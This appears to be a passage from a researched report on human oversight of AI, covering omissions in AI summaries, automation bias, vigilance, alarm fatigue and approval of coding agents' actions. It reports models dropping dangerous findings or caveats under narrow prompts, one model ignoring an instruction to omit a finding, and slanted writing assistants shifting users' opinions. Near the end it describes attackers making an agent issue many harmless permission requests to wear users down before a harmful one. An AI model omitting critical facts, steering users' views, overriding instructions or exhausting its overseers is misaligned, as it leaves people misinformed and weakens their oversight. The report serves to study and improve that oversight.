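The study did find that the tools changed the tone of what they summarised. They toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, and reduced political slant much more often than they added it. They neutralised 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them, and Xia and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of article may express their slant differently. Less anger may be an improvement for a newspaper reader, but forty furious complaints about brown water are evidence for the official, and a summary that reads "some residents expressed concern" leaves out how many people complained and how angry they were.

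*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that several language models framed the news more often than human summarisers did, where framing means interpreting events through emphasis and omission. Both findings could be true, because a politically neutral summary can still present a story as being about, say, cost rather than safety. The usual automatic scores for summaries largely miss such framing.

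A system is especially likely to leave something out if nobody asked about it. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each containing a lung nodule (a small growth) and an unrelated finding that could kill the patient, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, the four models tested mentioned the dangerous finding practically every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the dangerous finding.

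In the last case, the models can fairly be described as following instructions, because Shin had forbidden them to mention anything else. That explanation is less convincing for the detailed work-up, since a doctor who asks for one would want to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin argues that people make the same mistake for the same reason. In a well-known study, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it.

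Shin also tested three larger models on 24 of the cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, though it often reached its output limit, leaving only nine usable pairs for the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and still did so when Shin explicitly told it not to. Shin attributes this to differences between companies' model families, but Opus 4.8 is also newer than the other two models, which could explain part of the gap.

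The cases were artificial, and other language models judged the answers, so the percentages may not hold in a hospital. Short briefings are still a concern, because in a further test, answers to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger, while answers to the open request averaged 1,770 characters and always did. Similarly, if the official asks for two lines on sensor 4, she may not hear that the chlorine pump has stopped.

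A request for advice can also make a model leave out how weak the evidence is. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four recent models from three companies on six scenarios about businesses adopting AI. In each scenario, two things were correlated, but the data couldn't show that one had caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when the prompt was framed as academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. When the practical prompts asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one answer in 200 included the caveat.

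Of these studies, this one is closest to an official's work, though it covers only six scenarios from one field. It also shows why agreement between systems can be very weak evidence. Someone who put the practical question to all four models would usually have received four confident recommendations, and might have mistaken them for independent confirmations.

Asking the models in a single follow-up to reconsider their judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the caveat in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could therefore identify the problem, but the follow-up comes close to naming what is missing, and an official who knew to ask it would already understand part of the problem.

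### Suggestions while writing

Software can also suggest words as the official writes, for example when she explains her decision to her manager. If she types "The cloudy reading was probably" and the software offers "a sensor fault", she sees that explanation before she has thought of any others.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

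*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't realise it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-written arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. A news digest, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

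One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. But Particle.news reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text, which that explanation can't account for. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another possibility. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant selected which ideas they considered. The study wasn't designed to establish cause, and both explanations may be partly right.

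In all three experiments that surveyed people's opinions afterwards, participants wrote about public issues with an assistant that researchers had deliberately slanted. Nobody has shown that an ordinary writing assistant would have the same effect on an official who writes about her own field every day.

### Making omissions visible

An official can check a sentence in a briefing against its source, so errors are easier for her to find than omissions, which leave no sentence to check. To find an omission, she has to read the sources herself, which the briefing was meant to spare her, or already have a good idea of what should be there. Pilots are in much the same position when they miss a problem because no alert sounded.

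Giving the decision-maker access to the sources is necessary but probably not enough, because people rarely click on them. An employer could also require her to open two sources, which the system picks at random, for each important decision. Random choice matters because the links in the text lead only to reports that got through the filter.

The briefing could also list what the system left out. A short note that "this summary uses 8 of 12 reports", with the titles of the other four and the rule for excluding them, would give the decision-maker most of what she needs to correct the odds. This would work only if the count came from a source other than the filtering system, such as the laboratory's own register.

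The laboratory could bypass the filter by ringing her directly whenever a test fails. A contractor who has falsified the maintenance log would then have to corrupt the laboratory too. But she should ask where the laboratory got its information before counting the call as a second opinion, because a laboratory reading out the same sensor log adds no new evidence.

The authority could also assign someone, or another AI system, to look for what is missing. Shin tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the narrow reports from GPT-4o mini and the original descriptions, and asking it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It found the missing danger in all 24 cases. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had no such danger. Shin calls this a good trade, but whether it is depends on how common omissions are. If one briefing in 200 leaves out something serious and the checker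 wrongly flags one in eight of the others, the official will get about 25 false alerts for each real one.

The checker in Shin's test succeeded because it had the original description and a broad question. A checker that reads only the finished briefing can do little more than guess at what is missing. Even with the originals, it can't tell when the contractor hasn't submitted a report. To catch that, the authority needs a list, written in advance, of the reports due each morning.

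## Over-reliance on automated advice

The official could check the briefing by opening the annex, ringing the laboratory or asking for the missing reports. Most mornings she doesn't, because the briefing has been right two hundred times in a row. Researchers first studied this reliance on automated advice in pilots and in students using simple flight simulators, and later in doctors, online workers and members of the public making military judgements.

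### How a good record reduces checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed existing experiments and argued that complacency and automation bias both depend largely on attention. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention between them. If she keeps checking an automated system and finding nothing wrong, the checks look like wasted effort, and she moves her attention to tasks that seem to need it more. Because the system is usually right, neglecting it rarely has consequences, which encourages her to check even less. If she notices a failure, she checks more often again, at least for a while.

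Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of over-reliance on automation. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and participants had to deal with any the system missed. For some participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two levels. Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it varied.

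The varying system was as reliable on average as the constant one, so the failure rate alone doesn't explain the difference. Presumably people watched the varying system more closely after seeing it do badly. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught malfunctions very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This fits the idea that other tasks had drawn attention away from the gauges in the first experiment.

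A later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even among people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, the same review found that people trust a system too much when its answers are hard to verify. If the annex is forty pages of sensor codes, the official may therefore neglect it even with no other work to do.

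### Omission and commission errors in flight simulators

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond to an automated system when they can plainly see evidence against it. Half of their 80 students flew a basic simulator with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), both groups knew that the instruments were completely reliable.

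When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. These rates cover only the events on which the computer failed, so they can't show whether using it did more good than harm over a whole flight.

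Professional pilots make the same errors. In the study of the faulty engine checklist, which Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist recommended it, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and Heers later found that pilots tended to falsely remember seeing cues that would have justified their actions.

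Because of such false memories, asking someone afterwards won't establish whether she saw the contrary evidence, which makes it harder to tell weak automation bias from strong. Tracking her eyes may not establish it either, because Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who looked at the contrary readings but apparently didn't take them in. Someone who looked at the cloudy figure while thinking about her next meeting doesn't clearly fit either category.

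Still, some evidence supports using different remedies for the two forms. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's early work, the belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when contrary evidence was easy to see. When the evidence was harder to find, attention and effort mattered much more than beliefs.

### When checking is worth the time

Whether a check is worth the time depends not only on the chance of an error and the harm it would do, but also on whether the check would catch it. Let p be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

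p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error does as much harm as losing 250 minutes of work. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 250 = 7.5 minutes on average, so it is worth the 5 minutes. The official still misses 40% of the errors, so 2% of all cases end wrong. The table shows what happens as the tool improves.

| Tool's error rate | Average saving from a 5-minute check | Worth checking? | Cases that end wrong |
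|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 minutes | Yes | 2.0% |
| 4% | 6.0 minutes | Yes | 1.6% |
| 3% | 4.5 minutes | No | 3.0% |
| 2% | 3.0 minutes | No | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.5 minutes | No | 1.0% |

Replacing a tool that errs in 5% of cases with one that errs in 3% therefore raises the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 3%, even though the official follows the rule perfectly. The new tool would have to err in fewer than 2% of cases to produce fewer wrong decisions than the old one.

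By her own estimate, she is still better off with the new tool. She counts each error as equivalent to losing 250 minutes. With the old tool, the total was 10 minutes per case, from 5 minutes of checking plus 2% of 250. With the new one, which she doesn't check, it is 3% of 250, or 7.5 minutes. But 250 is probably too low when other people bear most of the harm. If the right figure is 500, the two tools are equally good, at 15 minutes per case. If it is higher, the better tool leaves the residents and the official worse off overall, unless someone makes her keep checking, which would reduce the share of cases that end wrong from 3% to 1.2%.

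Real people don't know the error rate, and they probably check gradually less instead of stopping at a particular point. The rule also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but experiments show that it often does.

### Correcting an AI system's mistakes

Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that people correct an AI system less when corrections take effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, supports this claim, but its findings are less gloomy overall. Online workers judged whether an AI system had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves. When they thought a figure was wrong, half of the workers only had to say so, while the other half also had to enter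 the right one.

Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though it didn't differ in a statistical model that took workers' characteristics into account. Having to find the right figure may have discouraged people from rejecting a suggestion on a vague suspicion. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm, and for the water official that is missing contamination.

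Workers who disliked AI reviewed its suggestions more accurately than those who liked it, because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues conclude that employers should pay attention to reviewers' attitudes. However, four of the seven suggestions used to measure accuracy were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%, so scepticism was bound to help. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would lower their accuracy much more with a tool that was right 95% of the time.

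Workers who saw three correct suggestions from the system at the start treated the remaining seven in much the same way as workers who saw three wrong ones. Three suggestions are few compared with two hundred briefings, so this isn't strong evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's account. But it suggests that planting a few mistakes on someone's first day won't make her careful for long.

Workers' success at catching errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the definitions to recognise. In the checking rule, d therefore depends on what the reviewer knows as well as on how hard she looks, so telling people to be careful will do little about errors they don't understand.

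### Wrong advice to doctors

Experts are somewhat more likely to catch an error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, along with suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
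| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice about twice as often as the others, but they still got only 46% of those scans right. That figure is rough because there were only five of them. The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

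A larger study did include cases without advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without advice. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from an ordinary AI model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The loss from bad advice was about four times the gain from good advice, so a hospital would need good advice in about four out of five cases to keep overall accuracy from falling. That ratio applies only to these two models, and a more accurate model might have helped more.

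Wrong advice from a language model can mislead even doctors who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors were randomly assigned to two groups, and the researchers put errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. The training didn't fully protect them from the bad advice, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

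Experience doesn't always help even this much. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Both findings can be true if experience makes people better at recognising an error when they look at it, but also gives them more reason to think they don't need to look. A radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, whereas a pilot can rely on the autopilot instead of checking the altimeter. The official is closer to the pilot, because the briefing is meant to save her from reading the sensor log.

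### Security and military decisions

People who know a little about AI may judge its advice less well than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

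The participants were members of the public, so trained soldiers might behave differently. The study also compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show that a course on AI would move any one person along the curve. If a course did, a short one could do harm by taking staff from mild distrust to overconfidence.

In 2003, during the Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues describe operators who followed the system's classification of the aircraft even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Patriot crews may have only seconds to decide, so this apparently strong example of automation bias may not meet their criteria, which exclude cases where people had an unreasonable workload.

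Jovchevski and colleagues apply that exclusion to Lavender, a system that reportedly produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. According to press reports, which the military has disputed, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name. The researchers argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the names, this was wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Whoever set the pace would then be to blame, as when an official is given ninety seconds per briefing.

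### The 2016 Tesla crash

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. In 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer. The driver, who was killed, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

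In the weeks before the crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tested Autopilot himself. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, adding that this was "not a recommended use". Because Autopilot kept working, he gave his attention to something else, which is the process Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

Kahn and colleagues treat the crash mainly as a case of users misunderstanding what a system can do, and they recommend standards for what users must know. McNeill's email suggests that knowledge isn't enough, because he must have known the product better than almost any other driver, and he knew he was misusing it.

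The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design didn't keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation into the update.

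### Rejecting good advice

An official who has read about such accidents might decide to distrust the briefing, which could do just as much harm. Suppose the briefing is wrong in 3% of cases and she is wrong in 8% when she works alone. If she stops using it after seeing one bad mistake, she will make nearly three times as many errors.

People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by having people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments may be useful for sales forecasts, but an official deciding whether to close a plant has only two options.

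Aversion and over-reliance can both make a person working with an AI system do worse than the person or the system would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

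The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. The most likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the advice is wrong, while people who are worse than the system often overrule it when it is right. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better at creating things such as text.

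The results don't show that organisations should remove people whenever AI is more accurate. The researchers compared average performance, and an official who adds a few small errors may be worth having if she also prevents one disaster. She may also know things that the system doesn't, such as that a contractor has been in trouble before. In many experiments, the person and the AI had the same information, which left the person little to contribute. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks. If the pattern holds, human involvement would now reduce performance in more places, unless people have something to add.

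Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference to how well humans and AI performed together. This casts doubt on two of the most popular remedies for over-reliance.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people make their own choice before they see the system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to keep people from accepting advice too quickly, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In the other two designs, participants had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

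Deciding before seeing automated advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore helps only if rejecting bad advice prevents more harm than rejecting good advice causes. It probably suits the decision about the plant, where the official could write down what the raw readings suggest before opening the briefing, but it would waste time on a routine notice.

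Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other sources of friction. A "reflection machine" presents questions about the user's reasoning before she finalises her decision, and a "defeater" is information that counts against the system's recommendation. Both target strong automation bias by showing contrary evidence to someone who might otherwise discount it. They resemble the follow-up question that restored the missing caveats in Okumura's tests, but they don't depend on the official knowing what to ask. But if the same system produces both the recommendation and the defeater, a fault in its data could make both unreliable.

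### Explanations and easier checks

Explanations often fail to help because people can read them without checking the answer. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw an image showing which parts of an X-ray the AI had used. With the biased model, the image could reveal that the AI was relying on something irrelevant. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 without the image, and the difference could have been due to chance. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies of professionals and others working with AI, found that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff.

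Some explanations reduce over-reliance, probably because they make advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI system's help. On hard mazes, an explanation that traced the route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a marked route takes less effort than solving the maze.

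A small reduction in c can have a large effect. In the earlier example, the official stopped checking when the tool's error rate fell to 3%, because a 5-minute check saved only 4.5 minutes on average. If a link to the relevant line of the sensor log cut the check to 4 minutes, checking would be worthwhile again, and the share of cases decided wrongly would fall from 3% to 1.2%.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis. They also found more bias when the system didn't indicate how confident it was in each case. The briefing could therefore list the four readings and flag the one that differs, without the recommendation to "keep open". The official would have more work, and on most mornings she would reach the same answer more slowly.

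### Accountability and training

Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. With professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect of imposed accountability. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots are already answerable for their passengers' lives, so having to answer a researcher's questions may add very little.

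Paying people for accuracy hasn't helped much either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, and accuracy didn't improve. A larger reward might do better, since the bonus was small and most workers had little chance of winning it, but a reward can't help people catch errors they don't understand.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency. Seeing an automated system fail seems to help more than being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to use an automated system that diagnosed faults. Students who saw it fail during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses. They still didn't check everything,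 and seeing the failures had no clear effect on how many followed a wrong diagnosis.

An employer can keep that experience fresh by planting errors in real work, one form of what Bengio and colleagues call "reliance drills". Suppose the briefing is wrong in 3% of cases and the water authority plants errors in another 2%. If missing a planted error is as bad for the official as missing a real one, for instance because she has to redo the day's work, she faces an error rate of 5% and checking is worth her while. She then also catches 60% of the real errors. Checking takes up her working time, and the authority has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. The drills fail if she learns to recognise planted errors by their style.

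A second reviewer is another common safeguard, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the second assumes that the first has checked, the total may stay close to 60%, and it could fall below that if the first also relies on the second. Fatigue and the number of alerts also affect how many errors reviewers catch.

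### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for decisions.

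Awareness is one of the weaker remedies in the research. McNeill knew he was relying on Autopilot too much, and the doctors in Pakistan had learned how to evaluate AI advice. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act doesn't deal adequately with automation bias. Article 14's other requirements may help more, since output that is easy to interpret is also easier to check. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official with ninety seconds per briefing arguably lacks that support, even if she knows about bias.

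Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because the second check adds little if the person making it already knows what the first person decided.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

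The list includes AI systems used as safety components in the water supply. A system that shut a valve when it detected contamination would probably qualify, but the vendor of the briefing system could argue that its product only summarises documents and that the official makes the decision. If a regulator agreed, Article 14 wouldn't apply, even though her reliance on the summaries is the kind of risk the article describes.

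## Attention under monitoring, alerts and approval requests

An official who is determined to check everything will still check less well as the hours pass. Suppose the water authority drops the overnight briefing and has her watch the live sensor readings instead. Nearly all of them are normal. She has to rely on her own attention and on alarms, but her attention will fade during the shift and she may stop believing the alarms.

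### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second. Participants had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times every half hour. He reported in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, so short shifts don't necessarily prevent it.

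Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines over time. On the overload view, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), noting that people rate such tasks as very demanding, and that detection falls more steeply when events come quickly or people have to compare them from memory. On the underload view, the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. People do report more unrelated thoughts the longer they watch.

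The two views suggest different remedies, because an overloaded watcher needs rest and a bored one needs something to do. Exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain Mackworth's results, since a telephone call halfway through, asking participants to do better, improved their performance for a while. Part of the decline in detections may also come from participants becoming less willing to report signals, because someone who has seen few signals becomes slower to believe that she has seen one.

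### Why rarity matters

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for a tool among other objects, a simplified version of searching luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people seem to give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before deciding they have found one.

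This prevalence effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted the same breast scans into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and into a test in which half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the test. A reviewer can therefore catch a much larger share of errors in a test full of them than she does on the job.

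Making errors rarer is still worthwhile. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to the official, cutting a system's errors from 10% of cases to 1% would reduce the errors that get past her from 1.6% of cases to 0.3%. If her miss rate had stayed constant, they would have dropped to 0.16%, so the prevalence effect nearly doubles the errors that get past her.

### One real alarm in 54

An alarm is supposed to spare people from constant watching. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 cases, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

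95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%,

or about one in 54.

An official who assumes that one of these alarms is false will nearly always be right. If each check takes five minutes, she spends about four and a half hours checking for every real danger she finds. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time, she should ignore the alarm if missing a danger would do less harm than losing those hours. But the same reasoning applies to the 95 real alarms, because she cannot tell them from the false ones. If she follows it every time, all 100 dangerous cases get through, just as they would without a detector.

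A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even with a 100% hit rate, only 2% of the alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference, and may be worth missing some dangers. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit called probability matching. The table applies this habit to the detector above and to two invented stricter settings.

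| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 cases | Share real | Dangers caught if she checks every alarm | Dangers caught with probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% | 95 | 2 |
| 80% and 0.5% | 580 | 14% | 80 | 11 |
| 60% and 0.05% | 110 | 55% | 60 | 33 |

The least sensitive setting works worst for someone who checks every alarm, but best for someone who responds to alarms about as often as they are right. Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were right at least a quarter of the time, so applying their result to the top row is a large extrapolation. Still, a vendor that advertises only its hit rate leaves out how often its alarms are right, which determines whether people will respond to them.

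### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be unsafe, for example because two drugs interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

A doctor may have good reason to override a warning about two drugs, such as knowing that the patient has taken both safely for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged only about half to be appropriate. Doctors were evidently ignoring some warnings they should have followed, which the override rate alone couldn't have shown.

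The number of alerts doctors receive at one time may affect their responses more than months of exposure. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts didn't steadily decline over time, as it should have if doctors were simply becoming desensitised to them.

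### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents now ask their users for approval in much the same way. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and changing files, and may request permission before each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of these requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

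Those approval rates don't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Testing reviewers with a planted danger gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

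The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own files would probably do better. The fall within sessions may also partly reflect differences between people, since someone who clicks without reading reaches the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of that check did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in six would be justified, which is far better than one in 54.

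Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the damage in 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request had given the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, even though approving it allows everything in the script to run. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

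Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up supervision. The Decoder reported, using Anthropic's usage data, that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Letting an agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong can be sensible, but users then face the problem Mackworth studied, of watching for something that rarely happens.

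Attackers can also take advantage of tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests. An attacker who can influence the agent could make it request fifty harmless permissions before a harmful one.

### Checks that miss the defect

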